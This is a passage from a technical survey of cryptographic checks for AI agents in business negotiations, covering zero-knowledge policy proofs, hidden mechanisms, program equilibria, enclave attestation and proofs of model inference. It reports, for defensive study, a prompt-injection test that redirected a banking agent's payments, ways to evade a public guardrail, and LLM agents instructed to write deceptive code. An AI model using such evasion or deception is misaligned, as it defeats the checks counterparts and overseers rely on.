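Signatures work especially well for permissions, because the principal who grants a permission can sign it. In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025), a user signs a mandate with a spending limit. The agent then proves that it holds a mandate signed by the user and that the price is within the limit, without revealing the limit. This is close to what the supplier needs in the sensor purchase. The buyer's agent cannot inflate its limit, because it does not have the manufacturer's signing key. But the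 proof does not show that the manufacturer has 52,500 euros in the bank.

If nobody has signed the number, hardware can at least identify the program that read it. Gopalakrishna combines a range proof with remote attestation, the signed statement of which program an enclave has loaded. An attestation that merely accompanied the proof would be of limited use, because an attacker could take an attestation from one exchange and a proof from another. The program in the enclave therefore ties them together in both directions:

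1. It reads the number and calculates the commitment.
2. It requests an attestation that contains a hash of the commitment, the predicate and its version, the nonce and the reference to the action. The attestation is then valid only for this commitment and this request.
3. It includes a hash of the attestation in the Fiat-Shamir hash when it makes the proof. The proof is then valid only with this attestation.

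The attestation and the proof must use the same nonce. If they used separate nonces, an attacker could combine a new attestation with an old proof that had not expired. The governance team can also sign the measurement (the hash of the approved program) so a compromised agent cannot substitute a different prover.

Gopalakrishna has tested this only against a mock attestation authority, software that signs attestations with a key anyone can derive. The tests show that the messages fit together and that the gateway rejects mismatched ones. They provide no evidence that the system is secure against someone who controls the machine, and the overhead on real hardware has not been measured.

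Even on real hardware, an attestation would identify the program but not its input data. The enclave has to reach the database through a host computer, which could tamper with the answer. To prevent this, Gopalakrishna specifies an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, but does not implement it. The connection would protect a trading company against its own compromised agent. It would help the manufacturer much less, because the supplier controls its own database and could enter a false floor just before the negotiation.

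### Other proofs that a request fits a policy

Several other projects use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an agent's request complies with a policy, but only some have measured the overhead. Wu and Gong's *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) covers departments that keep their records private from one another. Before an agent sends a message to an outsider, its software checks with the department that supplied the information whether its rules permit this. The department can attach a proof that it worked out the answer correctly from its records. Wu and Gong recommend these proofs when even a yes or no is too sensitive to disclose, but the proofs cannot help with that because they disclose the same yes or no.

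*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) ties a proof to an agent's secret key, a hash of its plan, a nonce, and a time. The proof shows that the plan and the agent's private attributes satisfy the policy. The formal model also requires binding the proof to the circumstances of the request, such as the current risk level, and to an explicit policy version, but the prototype does neither. The prototype also cannot ensure that the agent carries out the plan it committed to.

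Both systems use a proof method called Groth16, which gives short proofs but requires a trusted setup, in which someone generates the keys from secret random numbers and then destroys those numbers. Anyone who kept the numbers could forge proofs, so two agents that have never met would have to trust whoever ran the setup. Bulletproofs, another proof method, don't need a trusted setup.

Proving time also depends on the predicate. Provers first translate the predicate into equations, called constraints, and more constraints take longer to prove. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) measured this for blockchain payments. A comparison with a threshold added 68 constraints and no noticeable time. Proving that an address was not on a blacklist added 10,923 constraints and 359 milliseconds. *Prezta* (2026) avoids writing constraints for each policy by running the policy as an ordinary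 program on a virtual machine that can prove what it computed. This allows much more varied policies, but most of those tested took around 28 seconds to prove.

| Work | What the prover shows | Time to prove | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna | A number lies in a 32-bit range | 6.2 ms | Measured |
| Wu and Gong | A department's answer follows from its records | 45.2 ms | Measured |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | A plan satisfies a fixed policy | 352 ms | Measured |
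| *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* | A payment passes several compliance checks | 1.05 to 1.41 s | Measured |
| *Prezta* | A request satisfies a general access policy | About 28 s | Measured |
| Adapala and Alugubelly (2025), in *The Aegis Protocol* | An action satisfies a policy | 2.79 s | Simulated |

The times come from different machines and statements, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. For example, the 352 milliseconds include starting the software from the command line.

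The last row needs more caution. Adapala and Alugubelly had trouble building their system with real cryptographic libraries, so they simulated 1,000 agents instead. The simulation drew each proving time at random from a distribution they had set to have a median of about 2.79 seconds, so the reported median only restates their assumption. They also report that none of 20,000 simulated attacks succeeded, but the simulated attackers never adapted after a failure, and the simulation ran none of the cryptography they were supposed to defeat.

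Acharya's payment design has no measurements, and neither do two other proposals, Gabbay's *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) and *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), by Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski of the telecoms company Orange.

### Which rules can become predicates

Gabbay shows how to turn a rule into arithmetic. Each condition becomes an expression that equals zero if the condition holds and is positive if it does not. "*A* equals *B*" becomes (*A* − *B*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the manufacturer accepts delivery in week 12 or 13, with exactly 30 days to pay. For delivery week *w* and payment period *p*, the rule is

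(*w* − 12)² · (*w* − 13)² + (*p* − 30)² = 0

For an offer of week 13 and 30 days, the expression equals 0, so the offer complies. Week 14 with 30 days gives 4 · 1 + 0 = 4, so that offer does not comply. A prover can show that the expression equals zero without revealing *w* or *p*.

This works for thresholds, ranges, lists of approved parties and combinations of these, but not for "handle the design files responsibly", because nobody has an equation for responsible handling. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) similarly separates objective criteria, such as the weight of a bag at an airport, from subjective ones, such as whether a message intends harm. If a language model makes the subjective judgement, a system can record the model's input and output, but a predicate proof cannot show that the judgement was right.

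Many real rules are hard to place on either side of this line. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a human annotator sorted 54 rules of FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers, into those that a fixed procedure can check, those that need judgement, and an ambiguous group in between. Language models sorted them unreliably. Leaving aside the ambiguous group, the models were right whenever they all agreed that a rule was checkable, but they agreed on only 10% of the checkable rules. A company that relied on this agreement would make few mistakes but miss most of the rules it could turn into predicates.

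Even a checkable rule can misstate the policy it came from. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to extract rules from the written policies in a benchmark for customer-service agents. Of the 79 candidate rules for an airline, 29 had structural defects, as did 7 of the 53 for a retailer. One retail rule was meant to make agents identify the customer before doing anything else, but it blocked every tool until they did, including the only two that could identify a customer. A rule from a separate telecoms test had no structural defect but reversed the policy's meaning. The policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the extracted rule prohibited payment requests for overdue bills. A zero-knowledge proof that an agent complied with that rule would be valid even though the rule contradicts the policy.

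Even a correctly translated policy can permit actions that its author would not have wanted. Yu and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated bank in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent to send money. The rules allow payments only to recipients whom the user has named or has paid before. None of the 288 attacks got money to the attacker's account, but in 8 of them the agent sent the payment to someone else the user had paid before, which the rules allow. Their system does not use zero-knowledge proofs, but a proof that the agent complied with the rules would have been valid in all eight cases.

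Budzyn and colleagues call their use of zero-knowledge proofs "intention verification", but the proof only shows that the content of a delegated task satisfies a policy. They acknowledge that malicious results still yield a valid proof if they conform to the policy. In the sensor purchase, the supplier might promise to send the design files only to subcontractors on an approved list, and its agent could prove that every recipient was on the list. The agent could still produce a valid proof after sending the files to an approved subcontractor that also works for the manufacturer's rival.

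## Committing to a rule without showing it

A spending limit is a single number, but agents often negotiate by a rule. The supplier's agent might calculate its price from the order size, the delivery week and the factory's spare capacity. The manufacturer wants to know that the supplier fixed this rule before seeing the order and will stick to it. But if the supplier publishes the rule, customers and competitors may be able to work out the supplier's costs from it.

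Economists call such a rule a mechanism. It takes what the participants report, such as the most they would pay, and determines who gets what at what price. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026), first posted in 2023, proves that a party can commit to a mechanism, prove chosen facts about it, run it and show that the outcome is correct, all without revealing the mechanism to anyone.

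### Goethe's secret price

The older solution is to hand the rule to a trusted third party. Canetti and colleagues retell a story about the poet Goethe, who wanted to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his poems. Goethe gave his lawyer a secret price and asked the publisher for a bid. If the bid was at least that high, the publisher would get the poem at the secret price. Bidding low would not save the publisher any money, so he might as well bid what the poem was worth to him.

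Goethe needed the lawyer because he could otherwise have read the bid first and then claimed a secret price just below it. But the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount. Goethe would then learn only that the poem was worth at least that much to the publisher.

### A hidden price, step by step

With a cryptographic commitment, the sensor supplier doesn't need a lawyer. Suppose it sets a secret price of 11 euros per sensor, and any customer willing to pay at least that much buys at 11. To keep the numbers small, this example uses whole-euro prices from 0 to 15.

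1. A public random draw picks two numbers, *g* and *h*. In the arithmetic modulo 23 from the earlier examples, they could be 2 and 3.
2. The supplier's agent writes 11 in binary, which is 1011, and commits to each digit separately. For a 0 it raises *g* to a secret random power, and for a 1 it raises *h* to a secret random power. It sends the four results.
3. The customer's agent states the most it would pay.
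4. If this is 11 euros or more, the supplier's agent reveals the price and the four exponents, and the customer's agent recalculates the commitments. The manufacturer, whose ceiling is 12 euros, would buy at 11.
5. If it is less than 11 euros, the supplier's agent proves that the price is higher than the customer's maximum, without revealing the price.

The commitments hide the digits because each result could come from either number. Modulo 23, for example, 4 is both 2^2 and 3^3, so it could stand for a 0 or a 1. To change a digit later, the supplier would need to know both exponents. It could then calculate which power of 2 equals 3, but finding that power is infeasible with numbers of realistic size. The draw has to be random because a supplier that chose *h* could pick a power of *g* whose exponent it already knew.

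For step 5, suppose another customer will pay at most 9 euros. The supplier's agent must show that its price is at least 10, or 1010 in binary. A four-digit binary number is at least 1010 exactly when its first digit is 1 and its second or third digit is also 1. The agent therefore proves that it knows a power of *h* that gives the first commitment, and a power of *h* that gives the second or the third. To prove the either-or part, it can combine a genuine Schnorr proof with a forged one, as in the range proofs described earlier. The customer learns that the price is at least 10 euros, but not that it is 11.

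This protects only the supplier's secret. The manufacturer's agent has to state its ceiling of 12 euros. That costs it nothing in this sale, because the price is already fixed, but the supplier could charge more next time. An earlier version of the paper also described a way to hide the customers' reports. Such methods give participants more moves during the protocol, and so more opportunities for threats.

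### From a price to any rule

The same approach works for any rule a computer can carry out, because every calculation breaks into steps on single binary digits. The agent commits to each intermediate digit and proves each step is correct.

It can also prove facts about the rule before anyone uses it. In one of the paper's examples, a seller sets two hidden prices, one for a 50% chance of getting an item and another for raising that chance to 100%. The buyer reports how much it values the item. If half of that value is below the first price, the buyer gets nothing. If half of the value reaches only the first price, the buyer pays that price for the 50% chance. If it reaches both prices, the buyer pays both and gets the item for certain.

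Suppose the first price is 6 euros and the second is 4. A buyer who values the item at 11 euros gets nothing, because half of that, 5.50, is below 6. If it claims a value of 12, it gets the item for 10 euros and gains 1, so it has a reason to lie. This problem never arises if the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove that its prices meet this condition without revealing either one, so the buyer knows that an honest report is its best choice.

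The method also applies to contracts. An employer could commit to paying a worker a hidden share of net revenue, prove beforehand that the expected wage makes the effort worthwhile, and later prove that it paid the right share.

Canetti and colleagues set four requirements for such a protocol:

- Implementing: if the party that sets the rule follows the protocol, every check passes and the outcome is the one the rule gives.
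- Committing: whatever that party does, if the checks pass, the outcome comes from a rule that has the claimed properties and that the party fixed before seeing the other side's report.
- Hiding: an observer who knows that the rule is one of two, both with the proven properties, can do no better than guess which it is. This remains true after the outcome, if both rules would have produced it.
- Computationally unobtrusive: honest parties do little more work than they would with an open rule, and this work grows very slowly as the required level of security rises.

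The committing and hiding guarantees hold only against parties with limited computing power, and they allow a tiny probability of failure. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions about which calculations are infeasible, a protocol meeting all four requirements exists for any mechanism. The authors expect their pricing examples to run even on a smartwatch. For complicated rules, the theorem describes how the amount of computation grows but doesn't give a time in seconds. The proofs for such rules could be slow, as they were for general access policies.

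### When a check fails

If the supplier's agent announces an outcome that does not follow from its rule, the manufacturer's check fails. Canetti and colleagues call a violation of a commitment "publicly known and hence punishable", which assumes that someone will punish it. The supplier's agent could also break off after seeing the manufacturer's ceiling, leaving the manufacturer with neither a price nor a contract. In either case, the penalty has to come from a court, a deposit or the loss of future business.

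The proof also covers only the announced outcome, not whether the supplier delivers. The method offers even less for the design files, because a supplier could commit to the rule "never pass the files to a competitor" and then break it outside the protocol, where the manufacturer has nothing to check.

As with predicates, a party can prove only precise properties, and the paper acknowledges that this excludes respect for the spirit of a law. The method also doesn't help the manufacturer choose between two suppliers with hidden rules. Both could prove that honesty is the customer's best choice, and the manufacturer still wouldn't know which was cheaper.

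### Programs that read each other

A party can also make its rule credible by showing all of it. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each party submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts.

Suppose the manufacturer and the supplier have exchanged confidential files. Each company's program decides, at the same time as the other's, whether to keep the files secret or sell them to a rival. The manufacturer's payoff comes first:

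| | Supplier keeps the files secret | Supplier sells the files |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer keeps the files secret | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Manufacturer sells the files | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gets more by selling, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps the files secret, and 1 instead of 0 if the other sells. Both companies therefore sell and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept the files secret. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Tennenholtz solves it with a program that keeps the files secret (cooperates) if the other program's text is identical to its own, and sells (defects) otherwise.

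If both companies submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If the supplier submits anything else, the texts differ and the manufacturer's program sells the supplier's files. The supplier then gets at most 1, so it has no reason to switch. Because the penalty is built into the program, the companies don't need an outside punisher. However, something has to ensure that each company runs the program it submitted.

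In other games, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call solutions that compare program texts "very brittle". One extra space in the supplier's program would end cooperation. Checking what the other program does would be better, but this can become circular. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, illustrate the problem with two people planning a holiday. If each goes exactly when the other goes, they may both go or both stay at home. If one of them instead goes exactly when the other stays, no outcome fits both rules.

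A program by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld avoids this circularity. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) explains that the program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. Two such programs keep simulating each other until one of the simulations cooperates unconditionally. Every simulation above it copies this choice, so both programs cooperate. If the probability is 5%, this takes 20 levels on average. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always sells the files would get cooperation only 5% of the time and earn 1.2 on average, far less than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation.

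These solutions give up privacy. A purchasing program contains the manufacturer's ceiling of 12 euros, and the supplier's agent could read it. Scrambling the code would not help much, because an agent that can run the program can also try out offers. It could search prices from 0 to 20 euros by halving the range each time, and find the ceiling to the cent in 11 trials. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that having to reveal strategies or source code may make conditional commitments impractical.

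### Disclosing secrets only to a committed counterpart

DiGiovanni and Clifton try to recover some of this privacy by making disclosure conditional. In their main example, two countries dispute a territory, and the first offers to divide it. The second has a strong army and could prove this by admitting inspectors, which would get it a better offer. But the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, which the first country could then attack, so the second country refuses. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little and they go to war.

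The second country could safely admit inspectors if the first had already committed not to attack the weak point. In the model, each player submits a device that determines, based on the other players' devices, what the player does and to whom it discloses its private information. If all the devices are the agreed ones, the players disclose everything and act as planned. If one player submits a different device, the others tell that player nothing and punish it.

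Committing to a rule without showing it can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least what it could expect when punished, including the efficient ones, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Without such a commitment, a buyer and a seller with private valuations cannot always complete a deal that would benefit both. If the sensor agents both committed to splitting the difference, for example, they could then reveal their limits of 10 and 12 euros to each other.

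The result depends on the strong assumptions that each device is binding and can respond to the others, and that disclosure is verifiable. Assuming verifiable disclosure leaves the problem of source integrity unsolved.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also build an approximate version out of programs that simulate each other. If these programs cooperate unconditionally 1% of the time, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by submitting a different program. But sharing the source code may expose private information before the other side has disclosed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a sealed environment. They regard the model as an ideal that current AI systems do not meet.

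Even agents that can read each other's programs may fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes two assistants arranging a meeting. One prefers the first time slot and the other the second, but both would rather take the third than not meet. Each expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, so each submits a program that accepts only its own preferred slot, and the meeting never happens. The paper proposes a program that checks for such a clash and switches to the third slot if the other program will do the same. In the sensor purchase, two agents that insisted on 10.10 and 11.90 euros would lose the deal in the same way.

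### Whether the theory fits language models

The theory works best for rules short enough to compare, simulate or prove things about, and no such rule determines a language model's behaviour. The supplier could commit to a model and its instructions, but the method of Canetti and colleagues also requires a proof that the model never leaks files. Nobody can yet prove this about a large language model.

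Showing the model openly would not solve the problem either. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that one neural network cannot make practical use of another's raw parameters. They propose that agents write their strategies as source code and use language models to interpret it. The interpretation is approximate, but no exact method can predict what every possible program will do.

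Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read such code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, judged 87.6% of the programs correctly, and 84.2% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Newer models probably do better, but the test didn't include programs written to fool a reader, which a dishonest supplier might use.

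The researchers then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before each round, an agent could study its opponent's previous program, and its own program could read the opponent's current one while running. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff by any means, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the last group often wrote programs that seemed designed to mislead, according to a language model that judged the code. These agents did not earn much more than their opponents and exploited the non-deceptive agents only moderately.

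Little of the cooperation resembled Tennenholtz's solution. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple rules of answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Those rules work only if the players meet again, which two agents making a single sale may never do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the payoffs to simulate which agents would spread through a large population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players can take coins that belong to their opponent, the agents that maximised their payoff by any means displaced both other groups.

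Human programmers have also found it hard to use an opponent's code. In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament with open source code, program analysis proved so fragile that the top entries ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). In that paper's design, players write strategies with conditional clauses and a language model carries them out. This avoids the need for matching code, but players must still show each other their strategies, and both must trust the model to interpret them correctly.

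A signal that reveals much less than source code may sometimes be enough. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), language-model agents usually defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated more as a score of their similarity to the other agent rose. However, the agents have to trust whoever calculates the score, and two copies of the same model may have conflicting instructions from different principals.

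For now, commitments to rules suit narrow decisions that a language model can hand to a short program, such as calculating a price. The guarantee then covers that program and nothing else the agent does. The manufacturer also needs evidence that the program it has checked is the one the supplier's agent runs.

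## Proving which program is running: attestation and proofs of inference

The supplier's agent runs on a computer that the supplier controls, so the supplier could show the manufacturer one program, send its hash, and run another. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence that the supplier cannot fake. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which program it loaded. In a proof of inference, the supplier proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular reply.

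### Remote attestation step by step

Suppose the supplier offers to receive the design files in an enclave, where a program calculates a quotation, returns only the price and deletes the files. The manufacturer's engineers have read the code and agree that it does this. Before sending anything, the manufacturer's agent checks that the enclave is running this program.

1. The supplier's computer loads the program into the enclave. The manufacturer doesn't have to trust the supplier or its operating system, but it has to trust the hardware to keep both out of the enclave's memory.
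2. The hardware hashes the program as it loads, which gives the measurement. The manufacturer trusts the hardware to measure the program it really loaded.
3. The manufacturer's agent sends a nonce, and the program asks the hardware for an attestation. This document contains the measurement and some data chosen by the program, here the nonce and a public key that the program has just generated. The hardware signs the document, and the manufacturer trusts that nobody has extracted the signing key.
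4. The manufacturer's agent checks the signature. One certificate vouches for the signing key, another vouches for the key behind that certificate, and so on up to a root key published by the chip maker or cloud provider. The manufacturer trusts that company to certify only genuine hardware and to revoke certificates when something goes wrong.
5. The agent compares the measurement with the hash of the program that the engineers reviewed. Here the manufacturer relies on their review, and on whoever supplied the expected hash if the engineers did not calculate it themselves.
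6. The agent checks that the document contains its own nonce. An attestation from last month, before the supplier changed the program, would contain a different one. This check relies on the reviewed program to copy the nonce correctly.

The agent then encrypts the files with the public key from the third step. Only the program in the enclave has the matching private key, so the supplier cannot get a genuine attestation and then divert the files to another computer.

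The manufacturer also has to trust its own checking software. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that each kind of enclave has its own document format and needs its own code to read it. Because this code processes data from strangers who may be hostile, a bug in it could let an attacker take over the verifier. An agent that deals with many strangers needs a lot of this code.

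TrustMee lets the other side supply the checking code along with its attestation. That code could be written to accept a false attestation, so the verifier reports the code's hash and, where available, its signer, and the manufacturer can reject any result from code it has not approved. The verifier also runs the code in a sandbox, which limits the damage a bug can do, but approved code that wrongly accepts an attestation would still mislead the manufacturer.

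The basic measurement also covers only what the enclave contains at the start. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how some systems extend it by logging the hash of each file the program opens later. Otherwise, a program could later load new instructions or a different library without changing the measurement. This matters for agents because their instructions and model weights (the numerical parameters) are often separate files.

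### Attesting a guardrail around a private agent

The fifth step seems to require companies to publish their agent's whole program, which few want to do. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having them publish only the guardrail, software that checks an agent's messages and actions and can block them.

The guardrail is part of a public wrapper program, which the enclave loads and measures first. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent as secret input, so the agent does not affect the measurement. Everything the agent reads or writes passes through the wrapper. For each reply, the hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user can calculate the expected measurement from the public code, then check the signed measurement and hash without seeing the agent.

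The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Users therefore have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper contacted it over the internet. In the sensor purchase, such an agent would send the model's provider any part of the design files that the model had to read.

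To test the system, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the attestation 100 times and the reply 100 times. The verifier detected every change. This shows that the software makes the comparisons it should, but the researchers did not attack the enclave.

The guardrails and the agent's replies were 25 to 38% slower in the enclave. On one test set, the average reply took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Producing an attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave needs enough memory for a complete operating system, so the researchers had to rent a larger machine, at 19.2 cents per hour instead of 1.04 cents. That is still under 5 dollars a day, which is negligible for a 52,500-euro order.

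More seriously, guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, the content filter in the experiment, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki, a fact-checking tool, caught 81% of the false answers but recognised only 61% of the true ones as true. An attestation that one of these guardrails ran is valid even if the guardrail was wrong.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can test harmful messages on a private copy until some pass. In their example, a financial news agent gives false advice after its developer learns how to fool the guardrail. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail. They suggest keeping only written instructions private, since these cannot run as code.

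Another weakness of their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram is that it leaves the user's message out of the signed data, so the attestation covers the agent's reply but not the message it answers. This may be tolerable for a chatbot, but in a negotiation, a genuine "we accept your offer" could have been a reply to somebody else's higher offer.

### Keeping the program itself secret

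A guardrail covers only what passes through it, but the manufacturer may need to know something about the supplier's whole program, such as whether it has a back door. The engineers can calculate the hash of a public program themselves. If the program is secret, the supplier has to tell them the hash, and the attestation confirms only that a program with that hash is running. The supplier could write a program that copies the design files and truthfully report its hash.

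Standard attestation assumes that the developer, who supplies the expected hash, is honest. Imamura treats the developer as the adversary because it is the party that would gain from passing off a bad program as a good one. It may present forged or outdated certificates, or combine the certificate of a harmless program with the hash of a harmful one. The developer in turn does not want the verifier to learn its code. Imamura's solution uses two further enclaves:

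1. A builder enclave receives the secret source code and compiles it. Its attestation links the hash of the source code to the measurement of the finished program.
2. An auditor enclave receives the same source code and tests it. Its attestation links the hash of the source code to the test results and the public test settings.
3. The supplier runs the finished program in an enclave of its own, which produces an ordinary attestation with the program's measurement.
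4. The manufacturer's agent checks that this measurement is the one in the builder's attestation, and that the builder and auditor worked on the same source code with the same build settings.

If the supplier has a harmless program audited and runs a harmful one, the measurements in the fourth step differ. The agent sees only hashes, the test settings and the results. However, the builder and auditor programs must be public so the manufacturer can calculate their measurements and look for flaws. Otherwise the manufacturer would have to trust whoever wrote them instead of the supplier.

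In some older schemes, a third party inspects the code and signs a certificate that the code has a certain property. The certificate proves that the third party signed it, but not that any inspection took place. With Imamura's method, the manufacturer knows that a particular audit program ran on the code.

What the result establishes depends on the audit. A proof checker can establish that the code meets a precise specification, under stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, establishes only that none of those inputs caused a failure. The supplier can also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises the party relying on the result to prescribe the audit in advance. Even then, the supplier knows the settings and could write code to pass that particular test, as a developer can write code to pass a public guardrail.

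The prototype runs a syntax check and Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes, on Python code in an Intel enclave. It produces a signed audit result, but Imamura did not test the whole chain from source code to running program. Passing Bandit would be weak evidence that a program deletes a customer's files.

The same method could certify a secret language model. The auditor enclave would run a benchmark on the model's weights and sign the score together with a hash of the weights. A public server program would later load the weights into another enclave, hash them and include the hash in its attestation. The manufacturer would then know how the model in use had scored, without seeing the weights.

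### How far to trust the hardware

All of these designs assume that nobody can make the hardware sign a false statement. Researchers showed with the TEE.fail attack that someone with physical access to a machine can break this assumption. Imamura reports that they extracted attestation signing keys from current enclave platforms with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can sign an attestation for a program that no enclave is running, and the signature, certificate chain, measurement and nonce would all pass the manufacturer's checks.

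The attack needs physical access, so the risk depends on who owns the machine. If the enclave is in the supplier's own server room, the supplier has both a motive to cheat and the access to do it. Imamura recommends that a neutral company, such as a cloud provider, run the builder and auditor enclaves, because its data centres are hard for either side to enter. The same reasoning applies to the enclave that receives the design files. A neutral host makes the physical attack less likely, but the manufacturer must then trust the cloud provider as well as the chip.

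An attestation does not always reveal where the machine is. If the certificate chain ends with Amazon, as it does for Nitro Enclaves, the manufacturer knows that Amazon operates the platform. If it ends with Intel, the manufacturer knows that the chip is genuine, but the chip could be on the supplier's own premises.

Chip makers can respond to a known weakness by updating the affected components and revoking trust in the old version. Attestations from the old version then fail the certificate check, and the builder and auditor have to repeat their work on updated machines. If the new build has a different measurement, the supplier must also install the new program. Chip makers can revoke trust only after they learn of a weakness, and a software update cannot stop a machine's owner from accessing its memory.

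### Proving a model's computation

Unlike attestation, zero-knowledge proofs of inference do not rely on trusted hardware. Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights, then attaches a proof to each answer showing that these weights produced it from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Proving a run of a large model is much harder than proving that a number is below a cap, because the model performs billions of multiplications for each token (word fragment) it reads or writes. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just over 13 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Systems from late 2026 handle much larger models.

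Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, proved about 110 tokens per second. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens.

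Each FlashProve proof covers a 1,024-token request, is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Before the first proof, the owner commits to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. Proving took about 72 times as much processor time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The prover reached its speed by handling 24 requests at once, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

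Sable (Solberg, 2026), a system from the same month, proved all the calculations of a 32-billion-parameter model for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. A sequence of 16,384 tokens, long enough for a detailed negotiation, took 398 seconds. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the calculation, and after about 20,000 proofs an outsider could work out secret weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

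| System | Parameters | Time to prove | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s for one run | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second, in batches | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | 0.6 billion | 450 s for one reply, by spot checks | By design, but the security proof is incomplete |

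The proofs also cover less than the table suggests. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. As Solberg notes, FlashProve does not check random sampling, which chatbots commonly use to vary answers, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable covers the complete reply, including the sampling and where the reply ends.

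The model these systems prove also differs slightly from the one a company normally runs. Models usually calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of the operations. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable use a whole-number version of the model. In Solberg's test on encyclopedia text, this version and the original had the same most likely token in 86.3% of positions. On general knowledge and school mathematics, the whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. The substitute is therefore about as capable, but it will often word a reply differently. A supplier that wants to prove its agent's messages has to run the substitute from the start.

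*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, tries to prove what the original model did by checking a random sample of the calculations and allowing for small rounding differences. With the default settings, a provider can skip almost half of the work and still pass. These settings are meant to catch a provider that replaces the whole model with a cheaper one, and stricter settings need more samples and more time. Even with sampling, proving one reply from a very small model took about 100 times as long as generating it. Song suggests recording every reply but proving only a random 1% of them.

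In a still lighter method, the prover commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals one path through the network. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The evidence is weaker because checking one path can miss a change elsewhere. The proof also reveals the weights along the path.

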